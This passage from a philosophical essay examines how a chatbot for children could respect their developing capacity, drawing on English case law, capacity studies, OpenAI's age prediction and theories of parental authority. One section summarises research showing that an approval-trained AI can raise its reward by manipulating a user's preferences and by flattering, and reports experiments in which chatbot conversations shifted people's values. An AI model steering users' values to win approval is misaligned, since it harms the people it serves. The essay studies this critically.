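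Later that year the Court of Appeal considered the cases of two Jehovah's Witnesses, E and F, aged 16 years 8 months and 17 years 5 months (Granet, 2021, *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*). E agreed to surgery for appendicitis but refused blood. *The Inherent Jurisdiction and Serious Medical Treatment* (Patel, Gardner and Kelly, 2022) gives the risk of a haemorrhage that required blood as only about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The lower courts had nevertheless declared that doctors could lawfully give either patient blood to prevent serious injury or death, and the Court of Appeal agreed. *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (39 Essex Chambers, 2021) reports that neither operation led to such a crisis. A child's refusal can still carry weight. Granet mentions a case in which a judge allowed a riskier treatment plan without transfusion.

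If capacity is all that matters, it seems odd to treat accepting and refusing treatment differently. To understand an operation, a patient must understand what happens without it, so a child who can agree to it should usually be able to decline it. A defender could reply that doctors offer only treatment they expect to help, so a second person has already checked the child's decision to accept, whereas nobody has checked a refusal, which may kill her if it is mistaken. This is a sensible reason to treat the two decisions differently, but it concerns the stakes rather than capacity and would apply equally to an adult, whose competent refusal English law respects. The law therefore falls back on a fixed age, and E would be able to refuse the same transfusion 16 months later.

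For a guardian AI, the English rule suggests giving competent teenagers accurate information when they ask for it, while keeping the option to call for help over their objection when life is at risk. The comparison fails on procedure, because E and F had lawyers and a hearing before anyone overrode them, and a teenager whose chatbot alerts her parents has neither.

### What psychologists have found

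The judges relied mainly on common experience, but psychologists have tested children's capacity directly. *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982) reports interviews with 96 people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21. Each heard four imaginary treatment dilemmas, about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bed-wetting. The researchers scored whether participants made a choice, whether it was reasonable, whether they had rational reasons for it, and how well they understood the facts. Overall, the 14-year-olds did not differ from the adults. The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned less well but expressed equally reasonable preferences.

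With only 24 people at each age, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so it does not prove that 14-year-olds are as capable as adults. Participants also considered imaginary illnesses, and an interviewer explained the facts to them. The result suggests that Mira can weigh an honest answer about religion if the chatbot lays out the considerations clearly. It is much weaker evidence that she can make a sound decision at midnight, when she is alone and upset.

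Hein and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, studied 161 patients aged 6 to 18 facing real decisions about whether to join medical studies. An interviewer assessed four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applied to oneself, reasoning about it, and expressing a choice. The researchers compared the scores with experts' judgements of each child's competence. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.78, which means that a randomly chosen competent child would score higher than a randomly chosen incompetent one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

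Age predicted competence well. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. The best single cutoff, 10.4 years, sorted slightly more than four in five children correctly. However, the sample ran from early primary school to the end of secondary school, and such large age differences make children easier to sort. All teenagers are above the cutoff, so it cannot distinguish a capable 14-year-old from an incapable one. For a late-night chat, the study suggests that most teenagers can understand one clearly explained choice. But a child alone with a phone may not have a doctor to question or time to think, as children invited to join a study usually do.

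For *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, separately from psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, and psychosocial maturity only after 18. The researchers therefore recommend a lower age limit for decisions that people can make deliberately and a higher one for decisions made in the heat of the moment. Because they compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, some of the gap could reflect differences between generations.

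The ages in these studies differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Hein and colleagues asked whether a child understood enough to make one particular decision, while Icenogle and colleagues asked when general abilities stop rising. The multinational study is the most relevant to a late-night conversation with a chatbot, although it did not observe any. A 16-year-old who asks at one in the morning how antidepressants work can probably use a full answer straight away. If he has just had a fight with his girlfriend and wants help writing a message to humiliate her, it is better to suggest that he wait until morning. The same would be true of a 19-year-old, so a rule that ends at 18 misses some people who need the delay.

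### How ChatGPT estimates age

To apply an age limit, an online service must first find out which users are under it. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* reports that the industry's general term for this is now *age assurance*. The term covers age estimation, which can use a face scan or an email address, and age inference, which uses behaviour. OpenAI's "age prediction" is a form of age inference.

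*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 gets the teenage version by default. Age prediction therefore matters mainly for people who claim to be adults. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system can estimate age partly from the general topics a person discusses. The estimate can change over time and override the date of birth the user gave. If it moves an adult account into the teenage version, the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

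Persona, the outside service that checks the age of misclassified adults, may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days of verification and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults who decline can keep using the teenage version. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. This spares adults repeated mistakes, but it would also prevent the system from detecting a child who borrows a parent's verified account.

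### Who bears the errors

Neither OpenAI's January 2026 announcement of the system nor its help page gives an error rate, though the help page states that age prediction "is not perfect". The only available figure is in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The figure comes from an unknown stage of development, and there is no matching figure for adults mistaken for minors.

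The rates at which a system mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers both matter, because adults greatly outnumber teenagers. Engadget puts the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT each week at around 100 million, and the Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than 1 billion weekly users. If the system mistook 12% of teenagers for adults, 12 million teenagers would get the adult version. If, for illustration, it also mistook 5% of 900 million adults for teenagers, 45 million adults would be in the teenage version alongside 88 million teenagers, making about one in three of its users an adult.

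OpenAI could reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If *p* is the probability that a user is under 18, the teenage version is the better choice when:

*p × harm of treating a teenager as an adult > (1 − p) × harm of treating an adult as a teenager*

If the first harm is nine times as bad as the second, the system should switch whenever *p* is above 10%. OpenAI's default to the under-18 version in cases of doubt follows this logic, but neither of its explanations gives the probability that triggers the switch. A single threshold is also crude, because the harms depend on the feature. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the web browser Atlas hides explicit links in teenagers' search results by default, and the video app Sora turns off infinite scroll for them and does not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults. An adult loses almost nothing when infinite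 scroll is off, but may lose a lot if the chatbot refuses to help with a novel about suicide.

Adults who are mistaken for teenagers lose features or privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were given the teenage version. One understood the purpose but asked OpenAI to "find a less invasive way". Altman had expected OpenAI to ask for identity documents in some countries, and he thought this was worth the compromise to adults' privacy.

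The opposite error, mistaking teenagers for adults, affects those teenagers and any parents who assume that the protections are on. The teenagers may not know about the mistake and often don't want to correct it. OpenAI will therefore hear far more from adults who are wrongly restricted than from teenagers the system missed, and complaints could push it to relax the system even if missed teenagers are the bigger problem. Independent testing is the obvious remedy, but the results so far are discouraging, since the Institute's adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teenage version.

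### Age as a proxy for capacity

Offline, age limits have clear advantages. People know the rule in advance, and a shopkeeper can apply it in seconds by looking at a card. A birth certificate is hard to fake, and nobody has to answer personal questions. Hein and colleagues also found that age is a reasonably accurate guide to capacity over the whole of childhood.

In an 1860 case that Lord Fraser discusses, Chief Justice Cockburn held that a girl's "intellectual precocity" was no reason to lower the age at which she became legally independent, since precocity without control might injure her. Lord Fraser rejected the view that a child's intelligence is irrelevant, and he was right about considered medical decisions. But research on maturity gives Cockburn's worry some support. A very bright 14-year-old may reason as well as an adult when calm and still have much less self-control in a crisis.

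An age limit is wrong for anyone who matures unusually early or late, and the rules change in a single day. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, teenage protections turn off by default when the company identifies an account holder as 18 or older. Lord Fraser objected to fixed ages because a person's judgement doesn't change overnight. A service could soften the change by removing protections in stages from 16, or by letting new adults choose which ones to keep.

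Age limits are also much less appealing online, because a child can easily evade them by typing a false year of birth unless the company looks for other evidence. OpenAI does this by analysing when people are awake and what they talk about, and by asking some adults for a picture of their face. These checks cost money and intrude on privacy. Legal minimum ages for social media raise the same problem. The system also judges capacity only indirectly, since it uses behaviour to guess age and age to guess capacity. A night-shift nurse who asks for help with school algebra might seem young to such a system, but her behaviour has no bearing on whether she can make her own decisions.

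Age is still the better basis for settings that must be in place before a user says anything, such as whether strangers can message an account. At that point there is no evidence of the user's capacity from conversation, and a mistake is usually easy to undo. The case for considering capacity is stronger once a child raises a personal matter.

### Whether a chatbot could assess capacity

Lord Justice Parker thought it impracticable to judge every child on every matter, but a chatbot could at least ask questions based on the four abilities that Hein and colleagues assessed. Suppose Mira says that she wants to stop eating lunch. The chatbot could ask what she thinks would happen to her body after a month, whether she believes it would happen to her, why she wants to do it, and whether she felt the same way last week. She might describe the dangers of undereating perfectly and then insist that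 they only affect thinner girls. She would understand the danger but not appreciate that it applied to her, which a date of birth could not reveal.

Such an assessment would probably not be accurate enough to rely on alone. The hospital interview was designed for one kind of decision, and its results still differed from the experts' judgments about some children. A chatbot would need similar validation for many kinds of decision. It might also mistake fluency for understanding, which would favour articulate children over those who write in a second language or have a learning disability. Teenagers could pass by copying good answers from friends or another chatbot. The company would also have a stake in the result, since a lenient test keeps teenagers on the service and a strict one may protect the company from lawsuits.

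Loss of privacy is the larger drawback. To assess appreciation and reasoning, the chatbot has to ask about a child's fears, health and family, which reveals far more than her date of birth. If the company kept the results, it would have a record of her judgement that parents, advertisers or a court might later want to see. A child who suspected this might stop asking for help, just as Lord Fraser feared that girls would stay away from doctors who told their parents. A company that sends alerts to parents has also promised her much weaker confidentiality than a doctor owes a girl when assessing her competence.

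A designer can limit these problems by assessing capacity only when the result would change the response. Neither of Mira's original questions needs a test, because the right response to each would be the same however well she reasoned. A test is useful when, for example, a 15-year-old asks whether he can cut his dose of acne medicine without telling his mother. Two or three questions would show whether he understands what the medicine does and why his doctor chose the dose. The chatbot could discard his answers after replying. If he seems confused, it can explain more and suggest he call a pharmacist, but his confusion alone would be no reason to alert anyone.

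## Judging by the adult the child will become

When a child cannot yet make a decision for herself, whoever makes it for her needs a standard to judge it by. Parents often appeal to the adult she will become when they say "you'll thank me later". This seems a good standard for a guardian AI, because it appears to rely on the values the child will hold later rather than impose anyone else's. Some philosophers ask adults to preserve the child's future options, and others ask them to do what she would approve of as an adult.

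### Rights held in trust

Joel Feinberg proposed the first approach in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school earlier than other parents could.

Feinberg sorts rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be assaulted, while only autonomous adults hold others, such as the right to practise a religion freely. Children also have rights of their own, including *rights-in-trust*, which protect adult freedoms that a child cannot use yet but that somebody could already destroy. A two-month-old cannot walk, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate his right to walk down the street. Feinberg combines rights-in-trust into the *right to an open future*, which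 requires adults to keep a child's important options open until the child is old enough to choose among them.

Feinberg compares the adult in charge to a trustee. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that this trustee protects the child partly against her parents and partly against herself. A guardian AI could easily fill this role. If it stops a 13-year-old from posting a racist joke under his full name, it protects the adult who will be applying for jobs at 22.

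Adults are allowed to harm their own later selves, for instance by taking up a sport that could disable them. Children's weaker judgement is one reason to stop them from doing the same. The encyclopedia gives another, which is that what happens in childhood can shape a whole life in ways that are hard to reverse, while an adult has more chance to change course. This second reason applies even to a very capable child, and it suggests being stricter about a permanent public post than about a wasted afternoon.

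### Whether the right follows from adult freedom

People agree much more about what freedoms adults should have than about how to raise children. If every adult freedom implied a matching right for children, a list of adult freedoms could settle many arguments about upbringing. Joseph Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that children's rights cannot be derived from adult freedoms in this way.

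He thinks Feinberg's example of the legs is convincing for the wrong reasons. Cutting off an infant's legs injures the infant now, and would be wrong even if the child were never going to walk. It also destroys a capacity, whereas most disputes about upbringing concern options. Someone can have the right to own property without a right to any particular house. In the same way, a child's right to develop the ability to choose a career does not entitle her to any particular range of careers.

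Millum also reconstructs a more formal argument from Feinberg's remarks on autonomy. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Adults have rights that protect certain choices, so nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification.
2. A child who grows into an autonomous adult will have these rights.
3. It will therefore be wrong, at that time, for others to make the protected choices for her.
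4. It is therefore wrong for others to make those choices for her now.

The last step does not follow. Respecting someone's autonomy means going by what they decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A young child is not yet autonomous, so there is no autonomous decision to respect.

A defender of Feinberg could reply that some choices can only be made once. If parents publish every embarrassing moment of their daughter's childhood under her real name, she will not be able to decide at 25 whether strangers should see them. Millum could answer that her parents are already violating her privacy, but this seems incomplete, since much of the harm falls on the adult. Adults can probably wrong a future person in advance. Millum's argument still shows that each of these wrongs needs its own explanation,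 because nobody can infer it from a list of adult freedoms alone.

Feinberg's argument has a further limit that matters more for a chatbot. Even a sound version would cover closing off a child's options but not changing what the child wants, because adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. Millum says that nobody wrongs a man by putting him off whisky with evidence about cancer. Hypnotising him without his consent would be wrong because of the method. Feinberg's right therefore applies fairly directly to a filter that blocks information. It applies much less to months of slightly slanted answers, and an objection to those has to rest on how they influence the child.

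### Keeping every option open

Feinberg is unclear about how open a child's future has to be. In one passage he wants children to reach maturity with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", and in another he mentions only "key options". Millum thinks Feinberg's method requires the stronger version, since the method gives no reason to protect some adult choices and not others.

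The stronger version is implausible. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his daughter, which permanently closes that option to her, but it is hard to believe that he has violated her rights. Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She has also closed off options for her child, and she too seems entitled to do so.

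The encyclopedia summarises objections from the philosophers Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, who doubt that anyone can count options. Learning Mandarin might open one option or a thousand, depending on how one describes them. They also point out that some fulfilling lives are only possible if other options close. A gifted child who trains intensively as a musician may lose other careers she could have had.

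This last point also applies to languages and religions. A child becomes fluent by spending years with a particular language, which she cannot do while waiting to see which one she will prefer. Someone who joins a religion at 30 will not have grown up in it. Never committing a child to anything therefore closes every option that takes a childhood to acquire. A recommendation system built to broaden children's futures could make this mistake. If a ten-year-old is obsessed with chess and the system keeps replacing her chess videos with gymnastics and baking, she may end up much worse at chess and no better at anything else.

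The usual reply is that a child needs enough options, not as many as possible. The encyclopedia favours this view, saying that a child should be able to think for herself, act independently and choose from a range of feasible and worthwhile options, even if nobody can say exactly how many are enough. Millum finds this sensible too, but he notes that somebody must first decide which options are worthwhile, and the right to an open future gives no basis for that decision. This seriously weakens the standard, which was meant to avoid such judgements. The moderate version is still useful in extreme cases. For example, a child who never learns to read has too few options on any reasonable list of worthwhile options.

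### What childhood is worth in itself

A standard based only on the future also ignores that childhood is itself part of a person's life. Gheaus (2015), in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, asks readers to suppose that heavy economic responsibilities make a childhood worse but the later adulthood better. If childhood were only preparation, there would be little reason not to impose those responsibilities, because a successful adulthood could easily make up for a miserable childhood that helped to cause it.

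Gheaus thinks this is a mistake. She holds that play is good for children apart from the useful things it teaches them. Adults can enjoy play too, though they find it harder to lose themselves in it. Her article *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (2015) adds that a period of experimenting on the way to a stable self seems valuable in itself.

The clearest case is a child with a terminal illness. She will never be an adult, but according to the encyclopedia she still has an interest in avoiding suffering and enjoying her life. A guardian AI that judged every decision by its effect on her adulthood would have no reason to let her have fun.

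Defenders of the future self can reply that adulthood usually lasts several times as long as childhood, so it should normally take priority when the two conflict. This justifies giving the future a lot of weight, but not all of it. The philosopher Samantha Brennan says we need to know how much each kind of good counts, but neither she nor Gheaus offers a formula. A chatbot can reasonably steer a teenager towards doing his own homework. If it also turned every silly story about dragons into a vocabulary exercise, the child would lose something good for very little gain.

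### Approval after the fact

The second approach judges an interference by whether the adult the child becomes would approve of it. This later approval is called *retrospective consent*. Gerald Dworkin proposed a version of the idea for parents in *Paternalism*. He calls parental paternalism "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" of its wisdom, in a passage that Chwang quotes in a defence of the idea. On this view, what the child will come to welcome matters, whether or not she welcomes it now. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977.

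The idea fits many ordinary cases. Most adults are glad that somebody vaccinated them and took them to the dentist, even if they protested as children. The idea also leaves the final judgment to the child, though only after the child has grown up.

But betting that a child will later approve is different from having her permission. Ordinary consent matters largely because a person can prevent an act by refusing, and an adult who disapproves of how she was raised can no longer prevent it. Parents also have to act before the approval exists, so they can only predict it. That prediction can be a good reason to act if the evidence for it is strong.

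John Rawls suggested that guardians should choose for a child as she would choose for herself if she had reached the age of reason and were deciding rationally. According to the encyclopedia, this can be understood in two ways, neither of which works well. The imagined chooser could be a grown-up version of the present child, without her childish beliefs and desires. But suppose a six-year-old wants to sleep in a treehouse. A grown-up version of him might have no wish to, but that doesn't help his parents decide whether a six-year-old should. Alternatively, the chooser could be the adult the child will actually become, but who that is depends partly on what the guardians choose.

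### Why approval cannot choose an upbringing

Suppose that Mira's parents could set her chatbot in one of two ways for the next four years. Under setting A, it answers her questions about religion from within the family's faith and guides her back towards that faith when she has doubts. Under setting B, it explains the faith along with criticisms of it and alternatives to it. Suppose also that each setting tends to produce an adult whose outlook matches the answers she was given.

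| Upbringing | Judged by the adult raised under A | Judged by the adult raised under B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | Approves: it kept her close to what matters most | Disapproves: it kept her from thinking for herself |
| Setting B | Disapproves: it weakened her faith when she was too young | Approves: it let her make up her own mind |

Only one of these adults will ever exist, and she will approve of whichever upbringing, A or B, her parents chose. Parents who ask "Will she thank us?" will therefore get a yes whatever they choose. Consulting both possible adults doesn't help either, because each prefers her own upbringing.

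Kyla Ebels-Duggan writes in *Featured Philosop-her* that an Amish upbringing succeeds only if the children eventually live by Amish values of their own accord. So the fact that a child grew up to endorse her way of life doesn't prove that she had an open future.

Real upbringings are less reliable than the table assumes, and many people resent theirs. This makes later approval more useful for rejecting an upbringing than for choosing one. If most people who grew up under a rule condemn it, the rule has failed a test that should have been easy to pass, since it helped shape their values. Approval can also guide a decision when all the adults the child might become would agree. Whether Mira ends up devout or secular, she will very probably be glad that nobody taught her to starve herself in secret. Circularity is a problem only when the decision shapes the values she will later use to judge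 it.

### A system that changes the preferences it serves

Parents also shape the adults who will judge them, but they compete with teachers, friends and grandparents, and they can't run thousands of trials to find out which upbringing their children will thank them for most. A chatbot may answer a child in private many times a day. If its developer trains it to earn approval, it can earn more either by serving the child better or by making the child easier to please.

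Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that scores each action by a fixed rule. In the researchers' model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if the system showed him some. His scores are:

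| Bob's state of mind | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As he is now | −100 | 10 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose first that the system maximises Bob's total approval as he feels it at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so it shows him the theories. The researchers prove that, in a class of simple models where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if his long-run average approval after the change would be higher than any the system could earn by leaving him as he is.

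Retrospective consent corresponds to scoring every step by Bob's final state of mind. This makes the problem worse, because the system is rewarded for converting him even in a single step. The converted Bob scores the conversion 100, and his earlier objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity in the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate answers after seeing them. They suggest this may be one reason chatbots flatter.

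Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences avoids some of this but can stop him from changing. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about personalised assistants, which treat a user's current preferences as their target and may keep people attached to values they would otherwise abandon. This is especially dangerous for children, whose values are supposed to change. An assistant that learned Mira's preferences when she was 11 and devout might still be protecting those preferences when she is 16.

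The researchers then give Bob's numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. The pattern of approval is therefore not enough to distinguish education from manipulation. Telling them apart requires a judgement about which changes are good or which methods are acceptable.

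These examples are deliberately simple. They prove that a training objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. Two recent experiments suggest that their basic assumption is realistic. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations changed people's moral judgements for at least 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that a conversation of at most ten minutes moved people's stated priorities towards themselves by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with AI material that they could not discuss. This effect was short-lived, but the conversations never explicitly mentioned values, which suggests that a chatbot can shift values without anyone intending it.

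Both experiments were much shorter than adolescence, so years of use could have a much larger effect, or the effect could fade as other influences compete. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that long-term users can unconsciously come to see themselves as more like the chatbot. If that is also true of children, an 18-year-old's satisfaction with her chatbot would be poor evidence that it had been good for her.

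### Approval after full information

One way to repair the approval test is to count only the approval of an adult who knows the relevant facts, including how the system influenced her and what it left out. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this gives special status to one ideal state of mind. They compare it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

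This would rule out some upbringings. Suppose that Mira's chatbot, under setting A, hides the fact that people have left the family's religion and live happily. If her later approval would disappear once she found out, it was worth little. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a similar rule about how AI systems may influence people. A system must not influence a person in ways that are expected to increase her errors about the facts on which her preferences depend. The rule applies only to factual error, not to moral disagreement.

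That restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Two adults can know all the same facts about a religion, while one cares most about belonging to it and the other about independence. The devout Mira and the secular Mira could both be fully informed, and each would still approve of her own upbringing. There is also no fully informed adult to ask, so somebody has to guess what she would say, and devout parents and a secular software company are likely to guess differently.

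### Approval from every future self

Another repair is to require agreement among all the people Mira could become. In Carroll and colleagues' strict version, the system may act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction from every state of mind they could reach. Of the policies that pass this test, it rules out any for which another is better from some state of mind and worse from none. This prevents the system from sacrificing one self for another, but it is extremely cautious. With Bob, the only permissible policy is to do nothing, and Kanwal and Tran expect it would often recommend inaction in practice.

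For a child, the rule can also forbid protection she badly needs. It counts her present state of mind, so Mira at 14, wanting to eat less in secret, could veto an alert that almost every adult she might become would welcome. A designer could count only her possible adult selves, but one of them may still have an eating disorder and object. Ignoring that adult would be sensible, but it requires the designer to judge which selves are well enough for their objections to count.

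The rule's result also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in practice. Suppose Mira asks a chatbot about leaving her religion. If doing nothing means refusing to answer, then answering needs everyone's approval, and the devout adult can veto it. But doing nothing could equally mean giving the ordinary answer an adult user would get, in which case the secular adult can veto a refusal.

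Kanwal and Tran propose a more flexible limit. They estimate what a person would want at each point with the system and under some baseline, and limit the difference:

*distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences under the baseline) ≤ limit*

They also limit the total over time. They suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no help at all. For Mira, it might be a fair-minded teacher who knows the family's religion well. This rule restrains slow steering both towards the faith and away from it, without anyone having to decide where she should end up. However, nobody can observe what she would have wanted under another system, so any estimate would be rough. Kanwal and Tran also concede that comparison with a baseline is not enough when someone's existing path involves serious harm, such as addiction. The comparison would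 therefore be a poor guide to Mira's question about food.

### Protecting the ability to change one's mind

The remaining repair is to drop approval and protect only Mira's ability to revise her views. For that she needs accurate information, practice in reasoning, and enough independence to act on her conclusions. This is close to the least demanding version of the right to an open future that Millum describes, which protects a child's developing capacities rather than any particular set of options. Kanwal and Tran similarly say that when a system is unsure what a person wants, it should preserve her power to shape her own future, including by developing new beliefs and preferences.

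Critics can object that open-mindedness is itself a contested value. Some parents think steady faith matters more, and an adult who learned to question things will approve of having learned it, so the circularity returns. The best answer is that an adult who can revise her views can also keep her faith, and has some chance of finding out if her upbringing was mistaken, while an adult who cannot revise them is stuck with whatever she was taught. This should matter to parents who want their daughter's faith to be her own, though it will not persuade those who are certain they are right and care only that she stays. So the repair isn't neutral, but accepting it requires much less than accepting a full account of the good life.

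This standard also doesn't require parents to raise a child without a religion, though other considerations may limit their claim to pass on their values. Someone who has never been committed to anything has few commitments to revise. According to the encyclopedia, some liberals argue that an autonomous person needs traits such as steadfastness and learns them best by growing up within a particular way of life.

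Protecting this ability is another reason to give Mira both sides when she asks about leaving, and to correct factual mistakes on either side. The chatbot should not hide former members from her or present them as the only people who think for themselves. Reversing the case is a useful check. Millum discusses a child of atheist parents who wants to attend a church meeting, and most people who would answer Mira's questions honestly should want his answered honestly too. If a chatbot encourages his curiosity but treats hers as a danger, or the reverse, it is favouring one outcome.

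The check should cover months of conversation, because a slant too small to notice in one answer can build up over hundreds. Developers could run long simulated conversations with a doubting believer and a curious atheist and compare where the chatbot leads each one. The chatbot can also reduce its influence by suggesting that Mira talk to a believer she trusts and to someone who has left the faith. If she says at 18 that she is happy with how it answered her, the company should be careful about using her rating to train a version that will answer other 14-year-olds.

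## The authority of parents and its limits

Mira's parents may well object to a chatbot that gives their 14-year-old both sides of a religious question, since they, not a software company, are raising her. Suppose they ask the company to block all talk of leaving the family's faith. Most philosophers reject the old view that children are property, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, so few would now defend this request by saying that Mira belongs to her parents. Other accounts hold that parental authority has a purpose, which limits what a parent can tell a machine to do.

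### Trustees and close relationships

On the simplest account, parents hold their authority in trust for the child. Brighouse's requirement that parents act on a good-faith view of the child's interests fits this account. Noggle, in *Special Agents*, compares such a parent to a doctor or lawyer, who must serve someone else, has wide discretion about how to do so, and loses that discretion by failing to serve. A mother may therefore tell a chatbot to coach her son through his homework instead of doing it for him, without proving that this is best, but she may not tell it to hide from him that his grandmother left him money so that she can spend it herself.

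Noggle thinks the model is correct but incomplete. A patient has no duty to obey her doctor and can find another one, while a child is supposed to obey her parents and cannot leave them. Incapacity explains this difference for infants but not for adolescents, some of whom reason better than some adults yet remain under their parents' authority.

In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift base parents' authority on the relationship between parent and child. According to Strauss's summary in *Political Parenthood* (2025), they hold that a child needs an adult who attends to her closely for years. She learns self-control and empathy from this adult, and sees the adult act on their own judgement. Only a very few adults can be that close to one child. Parents also have an interest in the relationship.

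This account mainly protects what parents and children do together. A father could ask the chatbot to leave bedtime stories to him, or to let him be the first to talk to his daughter about a death in the family. He has a weaker claim over conversations he has no part in. Brighouse and Swift also deny that parents may shut a child off from rival ideas. *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values* (Robinson, 2017) quotes a passage in which they say that a fundamentalist parent who tries to do so misunderstands her duty of care, which includes equipping her child to judge for himself how to live.

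Strauss doubts that only parents can give children such relationships, since many children do well with extended families or communal care. Nordby (2023), in *Family Ethics and Child Welfare*, objects that Brighouse and Swift defend adult control too generally, and argues that the power a parent may use depends on what is at stake if the child gets her way. This correction is fair, because the reasons that justify a bedtime do not by themselves justify controlling what a teenager reads.

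### The parent as an agent of the child and the community

Noggle completes the trustee model by giving the parent a second role, which is to supply "prudence by proxy." Children can pursue goals, but their values are unstable and they cannot yet plan for a future self who feels like a stranger. As the child matures, Noggle thinks a good parent moves from making decisions for her to vetoing disastrous ones. This suggests that by the child's middle teens, a chatbot should replace a long list of blocked topics with a short list of dangers.

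The parent also acts on behalf of the moral community that the child will join, which expects its members to treat others decently. A father can therefore tell the chatbot not to help his son write a cruel post about a classmate, even if the boy would enjoy it and never get caught. Noggle thinks the child benefits too, because life is much better for people who fit into a community than for those at odds with it.

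Parents may also pass on their religion. Nobody can choose values without already having some, so a child needs a starting point, and her parents' values are the most practical one. But Noggle holds that parents may offer these values only provisionally, for the child to keep, change or discard. He says they have no right to make her closed-minded, withhold the skills of critical thinking, or shield her from the moderating influence of schools. They could ask a chatbot to explain their faith well, but they would have no right to stop it from explaining why other people reject that faith.

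Noggle describes the community as it exists in liberal, individualist societies and does not defend those societies. Parents who reject liberal, individualist values are unlikely to accept that they hold authority as agents of such a community.

### Parenthood as a political office

Strauss makes authority depend on the community even more directly, comparing a parent to an elected senator. A senator who wins an election has a personal claim to the seat, but its powers exist for the public's benefit. Adults can likewise have a claim to become parents, but the child's needs determine what parents may do.

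Children need somebody to make value judgements for them, such as whether an 11-year-old should stop reading at eight because he has a basketball game the next day. Strauss argues that one person or a small group should make most of these decisions, because the decisions affect each other. Public officials should not make them, since that would require the state to choose between ideas of the good life. Parents may therefore give a chatbot instructions about food, sport, music or prayer that most other families would find odd.

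Parents may not give up a child's basic education or necessary medical care for the sake of their own values. Strauss says there may be no fact about whether an infant will be better off in a city or a suburb, because she has no values yet that could settle it. This is plausible for an infant, but a 14-year-old usually has friends, interests and convictions that make one place better for her than the other.

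### The child's interest in an inherited identity

Robinson argues that states should favour parents' efforts to pass on their identities and values, mainly because children benefit. He cites research on young immigrants by Berry and colleagues (2006), which found that those who identified with their parents' ethnic culture were better adjusted psychologically. Those who identified with both that culture and the national one also did well on measures such as school adjustment. In a survey of 12,386 young Americans, Martinez and Dukes (1997) found that those with a clear sense of their ethnic identity reported more self-esteem, purpose and academic confidence.

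These are correlations, and an affectionate home could produce both a strong identity and a happy child. Robinson also uses ethnic identity as a stand-in for parents' values in general, but it is a poor stand-in for a particular religious doctrine. Still, the research gives parents a reason to have the chatbot speak the family's language, know its holidays and explain its beliefs with sympathy. It doesn't support keeping other cultures out, since the young people who combined two cultures did well. Robinson also opposes walling children off from the world or teaching them unquestioning obedience.

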